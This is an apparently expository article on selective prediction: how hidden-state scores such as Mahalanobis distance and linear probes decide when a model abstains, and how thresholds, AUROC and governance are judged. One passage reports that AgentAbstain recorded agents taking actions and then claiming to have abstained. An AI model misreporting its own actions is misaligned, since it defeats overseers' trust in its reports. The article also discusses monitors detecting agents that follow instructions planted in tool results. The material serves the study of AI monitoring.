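# Using a Model's Hidden States to Decide When It Should Abstain

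## What is an abstain decision, and how is it judged?

An abstain decision is a decision to withhold a machine-learning model's output and do something else, such as giving no result or passing the case to a person. The model might be a classifier that labels medical scans, a language model that answers questions, an image generator or the controller of a robot. In all of these, a wrong output can look exactly like a right one, so catching the wrong ones requires a signal from somewhere other than the output. One possible source is the model's hidden states, the vectors that a neural network computes layer by layer between input and output. In 1957, C. K. Chow published work on classifiers with an option to reject, and researchers now call the subject selective classification or selective prediction.

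### Silent wrong outputs

In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had made up. The citations looked real, and the attorney's checks did not reveal that they were fake. This is a silent wrong output, meaning that the system delivered it with no error message, warning or other sign that would prompt a check.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gathered 36 public failures of AI systems from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

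That 53% is less reliable than it looks, partly because Bajaj labelled every incident alone. A second annotator agreed with the labels on all 20 incidents in a sample, but checked only the kind of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj's scheme makes silent by definition; without them the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. The set also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software and arguably not AI. The paper describes its 50 incidents as "real-world", but 14 are composites, which Bajaj leaves out of the 53%. Public records also favour severe cases. Because the figure counts incidents, it doesn't measure what share of a given model's wrong outputs pass unnoticed. It does show that many failures serious enough to reach a court or a regulator triggered no alarm beforehand.

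### From a hidden state to a decision

A system that can abstain has a predictor, which is the model itself, and a selector, which decides whether to release the model's output. The selector compares a risk score with a threshold. The score is a single number for each input or output, and a higher score means that the input or output is more likely to be wrong or unfamiliar.

*Claim Laundering* (2026) describes a working example, a gate for software agents that carry out tasks step by step. Such an agent may stop too early because its record of past actions includes a success that never happened. For example, the record may list the phone's Wi-Fi as on while the screen shows it off. The gate takes the hidden state at one layer, at the position where the model produces its answer, and computes a weighted sum of its numbers. It then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which estimates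 the probability that the last step took effect. If the model proposes to end the task and the estimate is below the threshold, the gate blocks the proposal and the agent takes its best option for continuing the task. The weights come from past steps with known outcomes. Since the model computes the hidden state anyway, the gate adds at most 2% to the running time, compared with 56% or more for asking the model a second question.

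This score runs from bad to good, so one minus the score is a risk score. With f(x) for the predictor's output on input x, r(x) for the risk score and τ for the threshold, the general rule is:

- deliver f(x) if r(x) ≤ τ
- abstain if r(x) > τ

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in this form. Many other papers use a confidence score and reverse the inequality, which is equivalent but easy to misread.

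Judging an abstain decision also requires a definition of a wrong answer. This is obvious for a classifier but not for a generator, since many different captions can fit the same photograph. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar each caption is to a reference caption and uses a cutoff to label it right or wrong. All the resulting error rates depend on that cutoff.

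### Coverage, risk and the trade between them

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system delivers an output. Selective risk is the error rate among the outputs that it delivers. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the rule withholds. In symbols, with Y for the right answer:

- coverage = P(r(X) ≤ τ)
- selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y, given r(X) ≤ τ)
- false-alarm rate = P(r(X) > τ, given f(X) = Y)

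The table lists ten outputs, three of them wrong, from the riskiest score to the safest. Each row shows what happens if the threshold is set at that row's score, so that the system delivers that output and every output below it.

| Risk score | Output | Coverage | Selective risk | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30.0% | 0/7 = 0% |
| 0.81 | correct | 90% | 2/9 = 22.2% | 0/7 = 0% |
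| 0.74 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25.0% | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| 0.55 | correct | 70% | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| 0.43 | correct | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% | 2/7 = 28.6% |
| 0.38 | wrong | 50% | 1/5 = 20.0% | 3/7 = 42.9% |
| 0.30 | correct | 40% | 0/4 = 0% | 3/7 = 42.9% |
| 0.22 | correct | 30% | 0/3 = 0% | 4/7 = 57.1% |
| 0.15 | correct | 20% | 0/2 = 0% | 5/7 = 71.4% |
| 0.06 | correct | 10% | 0/1 = 0% | 6/7 = 85.7% |

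Delivering everything gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. Withholding the three riskiest outputs, two wrong and one correct, gives 70% coverage and 14.3% risk. The false-alarm rate in that row is also 14.3%, but this is a coincidence, because the risk counts one wrong output among the seven delivered, while the false-alarm rate counts one withheld output among the seven correct. Reducing the risk to zero requires withholding six outputs, three of them correct. Withholding another output can also raise the risk, which goes from 22.2% to 25% when the rule withholds the correct output with the score of 0.81.

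Each threshold produces an operating point, a pair of error rate and abstention rate. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines which points on the risk-coverage plane a learner can guarantee in advance. A system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input, so the paper examines whether a learner can guarantee zero risk and still answer some inputs.

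A system that can abstain can sometimes guarantee that all its answers are right, but only under a strong assumption: the labels contain no noise, and one of a finite list of candidate rules labels every input correctly. The system keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and answers only where they all agree. The true rule is among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. The guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite list, there may be no useful limit. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which any learner that ensures zero risk has to reject everything. Real data also contain noise, so a system required to have very low risk may hardly ever answer.

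A limit on risk means little unless coverage is reported with it. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, study a detector that finds cars in laser scans of the road. They set a limit on the share of wrong detections per frame, and a frame with no accepted detections counts as zero error. A threshold that rejects nearly everything can therefore meet the limit even if every detection it accepts is wrong. Whenever a limit is met, Patel and Jung also report the share of correct detections that were accepted. In some of their tests, most correct detections were rejected.

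Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. For the ten outputs, this area is the average of the ten selective risks, 0.128. Papers normalise the area in different ways, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes about its own figures, so values from two papers may not be comparable. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area also gives too much weight to wrong outputs with very safe-looking scores. In a set of ten, moving a wrong output from second-safest to safest adds 0.1 to the area, while moving one from riskiest to second-riskiest adds about 0.011. The paper's alternative divides the delivered errors by all inputs rather than by the delivered ones, so every such move adds 0.01. This change altered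 the ranking of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

### Why a good AUROC does not choose a threshold

The most common summary of a risk score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of wrong outputs that the rule catches against the false-alarm rate, for every threshold. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The ten outputs contain 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a wrong output and a correct one, and the wrong output has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

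AUROC doesn't specify a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. Suppose that 6% of correct outputs score higher than every wrong output, and that every wrong output scores higher than the other 94%. The AUROC is 0.94, which would look strong in most papers. But an operator who can accept false alarms on only 5% of correct outputs must set the threshold above the scores of all the wrong outputs, and so catches none of them. Accepting false alarms on 6% would let the operator catch them all.

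*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read the hidden states of language models. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined hidden states with observable information reached an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected 64.2% of its targets. In another test, a monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's result. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases. Gao had required at least 40 cases and so considers the test too small to settle anything, though missing all 38 is still hard to dismiss.

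The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that it may make a score look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a rule catches 64.2% of wrong outputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The rule withholds about 6 wrong outputs and about 50 correct ones. If half the outputs were wrong, the same rule would withhold 321 wrong outputs and 25 correct ones.

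False alarms can be counted per check or per task, and the two rates can differ widely. An agent may go through ten checks in one task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, Gao calculates that 40.1% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change when the inputs change, even if the detector ranks examples almost as well as before. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a detector between subject domains and found that the AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943, while a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 26–31% in the worst cases.

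A risk score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of errors, so that about 20% of the outputs with a score of 0.2 are wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between score and error frequency across the bins. Halving all ten scores in the table changes the calibration but not the order, the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. An uncalibrated score can therefore work well if someone sets the threshold on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. A calibrated score lets the operator read the threshold as a probability of error, which Chow's rule requires in order to weigh the loss from an error against the loss from a rejection.

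### Abstaining and refusing

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong, whereas refusal means declining because the answer could cause harm. A language model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is refusing, because a correct answer would be dangerous. A low risk of error is no evidence that an answer is safe to give, and a model can easily get a harmless question wrong.

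A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, can learn to predict harmfulness as readily as error, and a threshold turns either score into a decision. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies such probes and measures, among other things, how many of 250 safe prompts they flag. The paper distinguishes a probe's flag from a refusal by the model, because the flag comes from an outside rule and the model might still answer the prompt. Evidence about thresholds from such work also applies to abstention, but evidence that a probe detects harmful requests does not show whether hidden states reveal mistakes.

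### What "governed" adds

An abstain decision is governed when an organisation has set the threshold and the action in advance, something outside the model enforces them, each use is logged, and a named person is accountable for the rule.

Fixing the rule in advance guards against choosing whichever threshold looks best on the test. Gao's checklist for monitors includes the event that the score predicts, when the system reads the score, the unit used to count false alarms, the data used to set the threshold, and the downside of stepping in. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, too few to support even a 10% false-alarm limit. The raw false-alarm rate was zero, but Gao followed the rule fixed beforehand and reported no usable threshold.

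Enforcement has to sit outside the model because a model's account of its own restraint can be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026) records 115 runs in which an agent took the action and then claimed to have abstained. A model trained to decide for itself can also abstain at about the right rate and still make many wrong choices. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were right. Reinforcement learning raised this to 87.8%, but when the choice is made inside the model's weights, the operator still has no threshold to inspect or adjust.

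The system in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) returns only yes, no or "TBD", and other software decides what to do with each. An operator can send every TBD to a reviewer or require a wider margin of confidence. This separation makes logging easier because the operator can log the threshold policy without interpreting generated text.

It matters who sets the tolerable error rate because it is not a technical fact. Bajaj proposes that legal, compliance, product and engineering staff agree on a failure budget before anyone picks a model. The budget would allow one failure per thousand requests for uses such as credit decisions and five per thousand for customer-facing chatbots, with severe failures counted up to three times. These limits are debatable, and the calculations need checking. In Bajaj's example, a credit system has used 50% of its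 monthly budget, but under the paper's formula, five weighted failures in 100,000 requests would use 5%.

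## How is a hidden state turned into a risk score?

An abstention rule uses a single risk score, but a hidden state can hold thousands of numbers. To compute the score, an engineer chooses a layer of the network and one or more positions in the text or image, combines the vectors from those positions into one, and applies a function that returns a number. The function is usually either a measure of distance from ordinary data, which requires no examples of wrong outputs, or a probe trained on outputs labeled right or wrong.

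### Choosing the vector

At each layer, an image classifier produces many channels, each a small grid of numbers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) averaged each grid to one number, so a layer with 512 channels gives a vector of 512 numbers. They did this at several layers because the last one wasn't always the most useful. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better.

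A language model computes a vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 36-layer model that writes a 200-token answer produces 7,200 vectors for the answer alone. Common choices for the risk score are the vector at the end of the prompt (before the answer exists), the vector at the answer's second-to-last token, and the average of the vectors over all the answer's tokens (mean pooling).

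The choice matters a lot. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested all three on detecting answers with claims that the supplied documents didn't support. Across four models, AUROC was 0.733 to 0.803 with mean pooling, 0.632 to 0.703 with the second-last token, and about 0.52 with the end of the prompt, which is hardly better than guessing.

There is less agreement about which layer to use. Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results from layers 50% to 58% of the way through the network, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested factual, mathematical and medical questions and got their best results from deeper layers, typically 68% to 89% of the way through. An engineer has to search for the best layer for each new model and task, using data kept separate from the final test.

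Even the numeric precision of the computation affects the score. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran a model at a different precision from the one used to fit the probe, the AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. So an organisation that fixes a threshold in advance should also fix the layer, positions, pooling and precision, because changing any of them changes the score.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose that someone has collected the vectors of many ordinary inputs. Their mean is μ. Their covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the vector varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector z from this collection is

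d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by the spread of the ordinary data in that direction. For example, if the data are two-number vectors with mean (0,0), no correlation, and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the points (4,0) and (0,4) are both at a straight-line distance of 4 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance of (4,0) is √(16/4) = 2, and that of (0,4) is √(16/1) = 4. The point (0,4) is more unusual because ordinary data reach 4 fairly often along the first axis and almost never along the second.

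The distance also depends on the correlation between the two numbers. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the numbers usually rise and fall together. The point (1,1) fits this pattern and has a distance of about 1.05, while (1,−1) does not fit it and has a distance of about 3.16.

Many papers leave out the square root, which turns the 2 and 4 of the first example into 4 and 16. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but a threshold set on one scale does not apply to the other.

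A classifier has several classes, and a vector typical of cats may be far from the mean of all the images. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated a mean μ_c for each class c and used the squared distance to the nearest one:

r(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ describes how training vectors spread around the mean of their own class, pooled over all the classes.

The method assumes that each class's vectors form a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional version of the bell curve, and that all the clouds have the same shape, or covariance. Lee and colleagues base this assumption on softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final numbers into class probabilities. If the clouds are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the vector has exactly the softmax form. The softmax form doesn't imply that the clouds are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues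 claim only that a softmax classifier's vectors "might" be. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and matched the network's own accuracy.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes that match as support for the Gaussian assumption. This seems too generous, because accuracy depends on which mean is nearest, while a risk score depends on how far ordinary vectors spread from the mean, and a fitted Gaussian can get that spread wrong even when its mean is right. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the method works much better on some models than on others. They also found that the lengths of the vectors vary strongly, which they take as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is severely violated. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance gave significant and consistent gains across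 44 models.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC measures how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, not wrong outputs from correct ones. The results don't show whether unfamiliar inputs also lead to wrong outputs.

| Score | Unfamiliar images caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
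|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the image and rescales the probabilities | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| The same, with the image adjusted first | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Several layers combined | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Several layers combined, with the image adjusted first | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance performs better than the class probability but worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement comes from two additions. The first changes every pixel slightly to bring the image closer to the nearest class, which helped separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones in these experiments. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers.

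Lee and colleagues chose the size of the pixel change and the layer weights using 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset that they then tested on. An operator seldom knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. In a fairer test, they tuned the method on ordinary images and on copies altered to fool the classifier. The share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for a network trained on 100 classes it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, although they write that performance holds up. ODIN, tuned the same way, caught only 12.2% with the 100-class network, so the distance was still the better score.

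Results for text classifiers are similar. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained models to sort requests to a digital assistant by intent, then tested whether a score could detect requests that matched no known intent. On a dataset with 150 intents, the distance computed on a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, reached an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the highest class probability. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance missed 7.3% of the unmatched requests, while the probability missed 12.5%. When the vectors came from an older kind of network, the distance had a lower AUROC than the probability on one of the datasets (0.871 against 0.937). Even with RoBERTa, the distance missed some requests that resembled a known intent. For example, it accepted a request to read a friend's text message because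 the system had an intent for sending text messages.

### TRUST-LAPSE

In *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) used the distance in an abstention rule called TRUST-LAPSE, which compares a "mistrust" score with a threshold. The score is a Mahalanobis distance multiplied by a second quantity that depends on cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the new vector and stored training vectors. TRUST-LAPSE also estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one.

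The AUROC was 0.739 for spoken digits, 0.771 for detecting seizures in brain recordings and 0.814 for images. The leads over the best competitor were 5.9, 12.4 and 3.9 points, although according to the abstract the method leads others by more than 10 points. On spoken digits, most of the gain came from using separate covariance matrices, which raised the score from 0.658 with Lee and colleagues' version of the distance to 0.728. The full product scored 0.739. Keeping 2% of the training vectors worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.7385 against 0.7399).

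The results of the audio test also depended on which recordings counted as unfamiliar. The classifier had learned digits from one collection of recordings and could recognise digits from another, so Bhaskhar and colleagues first counted both collections as ordinary and only other spoken words as unfamiliar. When they counted the second collection as unfamiliar too, TRUST-LAPSE fell to 0.506, while a rival method rose from 0.644 to 0.821. The rival method runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. It was mostly detecting which collection a recording came from, so a rule that used its score to decide when to abstain would withhold many correct answers.

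TRUST-LAPSE can also compare a window of 25 or 50 recent scores with a reference window to detect a change in the input stream. More than 90% of simulated streams had an error rate below 20%. But Bhaskhar and colleagues separated "trust" from "flag" by clustering the scores from the test streams themselves. A governed rule needs a cutoff chosen beforehand, so it may not match these results.

### Relative distance

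Mahalanobis distance often fails on inputs that resemble the training data, such as a new breed of dog shown to a classifier of other breeds. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a background distribution, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

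relative distance = squared distance to the nearest class − squared distance to the background

Here is how the subtraction helps. Suppose that two equally common classes have means (−3,0) and (3,0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The background has its mean at (0,0), a variance of 10 along the first axis, which includes the gap between the classes, and a variance of 1 along the second. Now compare two inputs:

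- (3,3) matches the second class on the axis that tells the classes apart, and is odd only on the other axis. Its squared distance to the class is 9 and to the background 9.9, so its relative distance is −0.9.
- (0,0) falls midway between the classes and looks like neither. Its squared distance to each class is 9 and to the background 0, so its relative distance is 9.

The plain distance doesn't distinguish these inputs. The relative distance identifies the one that fits neither class, because oddness unrelated to class appears in both terms and cancels. With hundreds of dimensions, such oddness can outweigh the differences that do relate to class. But if (3,3) is odd because the camera is broken, the cancellation also hides the fault.

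The relative version still depends on Gaussian assumptions. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that it loses effectiveness in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The covariance matrix of a 2,560-number vector has about 3.3 million distinct entries. With fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant to every variance.

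### Why one Gaussian fits text generators badly

A translation model or a chatbot has no short list of classes, so the simplest approach is to fit one Gaussian to all the vectors. The resulting scores can be badly misleading if the ordinary vectors form several clusters. For example, one-number vectors might form two equal clusters, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. A vector at 0, where there are practically no data, gets a distance of 0, the safest possible score, while an ordinary vector at 5 gets 0.98.

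In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue that a single Gaussian can be a poor fit for the hidden states of real text generators. They plotted the hidden states of translation models in two dimensions and found several clusters, which the mean of the fitted Gaussian did not represent. Their own detector, Rainproof, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens instead of hidden states. One version needs no reference data, and another compares the probabilities with those from ordinary inputs.

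| AUROC by type of unfamiliar input | Single Gaussian on hidden states | Rainproof, no reference data | Rainproof, with reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish model | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Another subject, such as medical text | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Another kind of conversation | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The single Gaussian does worst on changes of subject. On changes of language and conversation, it beats one version of Rainproof and loses to the other. In a harder test, detecting German inputs to BLOOMZ, a larger model not specifically trained on German, the Gaussian scored 0.66 and the best version of Rainproof scored 0.71. The evidence that the clusters cause the Gaussian's weakness consists of two plots. Fitting several Gaussians to the same hidden states and checking whether the AUROC rises would test this directly.

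Results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) suggest that a crude score can be good enough when the model is strong. Barkley and colleagues fitted one Gaussian, without any labels, to the hidden states of image and language models. They compared it with ReSCOPED, a small diffusion model that measures the local shape of the data around each vector. On weaker models, either method could do better, depending on the dataset. On the strongest ones, both worked well and the gap nearly vanished. In the image models they plotted, the ordinary vectors spread out more but the unfamiliar ones moved even further away, so the vectors hadn't simply become more Gaussian. These results don't refute Darrin and colleagues, since the language tests used short requests and reviews rather than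 translations.

### Neighbours and reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require fitting a Gaussian. The system stores the vectors of ordinary inputs, and the risk score is the distance from the new vector to the closest of them. Using the tenth closest instead, for example, prevents one unusual stored example from making a strange input look safe. In the example with clusters at −5 and 5, a vector at 5 has many close neighbours and a vector at 0 has none, so the vector at 0 correctly gets the higher risk score. The system has to store the vectors and search them for every input, though a random sample of the training data may be enough, as TRUST-LAPSE's 2% suggests. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance, since ordinary distance treats all directions alike.

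An autoencoder is a small network that compresses a vector z into a few numbers and then rebuilds it as ẑ. It is trained only on ordinary vectors, and the risk score is its reconstruction error, ‖z − ẑ‖². This error is meant to be low for familiar vectors and high for strange ones.

On the earlier data, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, a linear autoencoder that can keep only one number will keep the position along the first axis, where the data vary most. It rebuilds (4,0) with an error of 0 and turns (0,4) into (0,0), with an error of 16. But it also rebuilds (100,0) with an error of 0, although no ordinary vector lies near that point. Reconstruction methods are also sensitive to the size of the bottleneck, according to Barkley and colleagues. An autoencoder can copy anything if it keeps too many numbers, and it rebuilds ordinary vectors badly if it keeps too few.

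### Linear probes

A probe learns from examples in which the outcome is known. The standard version is logistic regression on the hidden state h:

r(h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h using the weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate for software agents described earlier works the same way but without the constant. With h = (2,−1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and the risk score is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b so that wrong outputs get scores near 1 and correct outputs get scores near 0.

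The probe's score changes only when h moves along the direction of w, so it doesn't measure distance from the training data. The vector (52, −81) also gives a total of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, no matter how far it is from the training examples. A probe can therefore give a confident score to an input unlike any it was trained on, while a distance score can be low for an ordinary question that the model gets wrong.

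Training a probe requires labels, which are easiest to get when a program can check the model's answers. Mrykhin and Malykh used 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA (short factual questions), 6,473 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 8,000 from MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). For TriviaQA, a program looked for a match between the reference answer and the text of the model's answer. For the other two, it compared the final number or choice. Text matching is quick, but it may mark a correct answer as wrong if the wording is unusual, and the probe is then trained on a wrong label.

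The prompt embedding probe adds a few trainable vectors to the language model's input and keeps the model itself frozen. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe's weights, so that the model's hidden states become easier for the probe to use. With five added vectors of 4,096 numbers each, training adjusts 24,577 values, including the probe's weights. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe and then of the prompt embedding probe, for three sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

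| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The added vectors helped in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the smallest model on medical questions, both probes performed close to chance. The size of the gain on mathematics is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.146 for the largest model.

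These gains may not carry over to other subjects. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for another model, Gemma 3 12B, on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. The linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the prompt embedding probe between 0.52 and 0.63. So a probe trained on trivia and mathematics is almost no use for judging medical answers.

### Before the answer or after it

The prompt-end vector is available before the model has written anything, so a high score there can save the cost of generating an answer. A score taken afterwards can use the answer itself. (Scoring the answer token by token while the model writes it is a further option, with problems of its own.)

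Mrykhin and Malykh's results are encouraging for early scoring. Their prompt embedding probe, applied before the answer, beat the ordinary linear probe applied after it in eight of nine cases. But Rathmayr and colleagues found almost no useful signal at the end of the prompt.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Mrykhin and Malykh's probe used the hidden states of the model that was about to answer, and those states can reflect how hard the question is for that model. Rathmayr and colleagues used a dataset that pairs each prompt with answers from six different models, and they computed the hidden states with a separate model. Since a language model processes text from left to right, its state at the end of the prompt is the same for all six answers. A score computed from that state therefore can't be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same prompt.

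### Using a second model's hidden states

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually return text and keep the hidden states to themselves. Rathmayr and colleagues get around this with an observer, a second language model whose hidden states are open. The observer takes in the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and writes nothing. The steps are then:

1. Take the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, for the answer's tokens only, and average them.
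2. Rescale each number using its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
3. Reduce the vector to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Apply logistic regression.

The training data were 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage that the source documents didn't support. An answer with any such passage counted as bad. The score therefore measures whether the documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true, so an answer that repeats an error in the documents should pass.

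On 2,700 test answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 with the smallest observer (3 billion parameters) and 0.894 with the largest (14 billion). LettuceDetect, a model trained on the same annotations to mark unsupported passages directly, reached 0.864. Averaging the probe's and LettuceDetect's scores for each answer, with slightly more weight on the probe, gave 0.924. Prompting the observers to judge whether any part of the answer lacked support gave only 0.418 to 0.728. That comparison is a bit unfair, because Rathmayr and colleagues wrote one prompt and didn't tune it, and a result below 0.5 suggests that the prompt failed on that model.

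The third step, or something similar, is essential. Without it, and with default settings, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on the test data, so it had largely memorised the training examples. A stronger penalty on large weights fixed the problem slightly better than the third step did.

The headline figures are also somewhat inflated. GPT-4 gave unsupported answers 9.3% of the time and Mistral-7B 55.8%, so a score can get a higher AUROC on the mixed test set if it partly reflects which model wrote an answer. When AUROC was calculated separately for each model's answers, the 14-billion-parameter observer averaged 0.857, with a range from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for one of the Llama models. Rathmayr and colleagues also chose some settings using the test set, though they estimate that this added little to the results.

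To test the probe on unfamiliar generators, Rathmayr and colleagues removed one generator at a time from the training data. The AUROC changed by at most about 0.02. However, all six generators date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler mistakes. Changing the dataset hurt performance more. On HaluEval, another collection of hallucinated answers, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

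Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier work on probing a separate model in this way. Mrykhin and Malykh ran a similar test, training a probe on one model's answers and applying it to another's. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given set of answers was usually the largest model, whether or not it had written them.

### Access, labels and compute

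| Score | Access | Labels | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance by class | Hidden states of the model and its training data | The class of each training example | One pass over the training data, then a distance to each class |
| Mahalanobis distance, single Gaussian | Hidden states for ordinary inputs | None | In Darrin and colleagues' test, 40 seconds to fit and 3 milliseconds per input |
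| Nearest neighbour | Hidden states, plus a store of ordinary vectors | None | A search through the store for each input |
| Autoencoder | Hidden states for ordinary inputs | None | Training a small network, then running it on each input |
| Linear probe | Hidden states of the generator | Right or wrong for each training output | One weighted sum per output |
| Prompt embedding probe | Hidden states, and the ability to insert vectors into the input | Right or wrong for each training output | From 85 minutes to 27 hours of training in two reported cases |
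| Observer probe | The generator's text and the hidden states of a second model | Supported or unsupported for each training answer | 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre chip |

The "none" in the labels column applies only to computing the score. Estimating how many wrong outputs a threshold will catch still requires labelled examples, and Lee and colleagues' tuned version also needed examples of unfamiliar images for the tuning.

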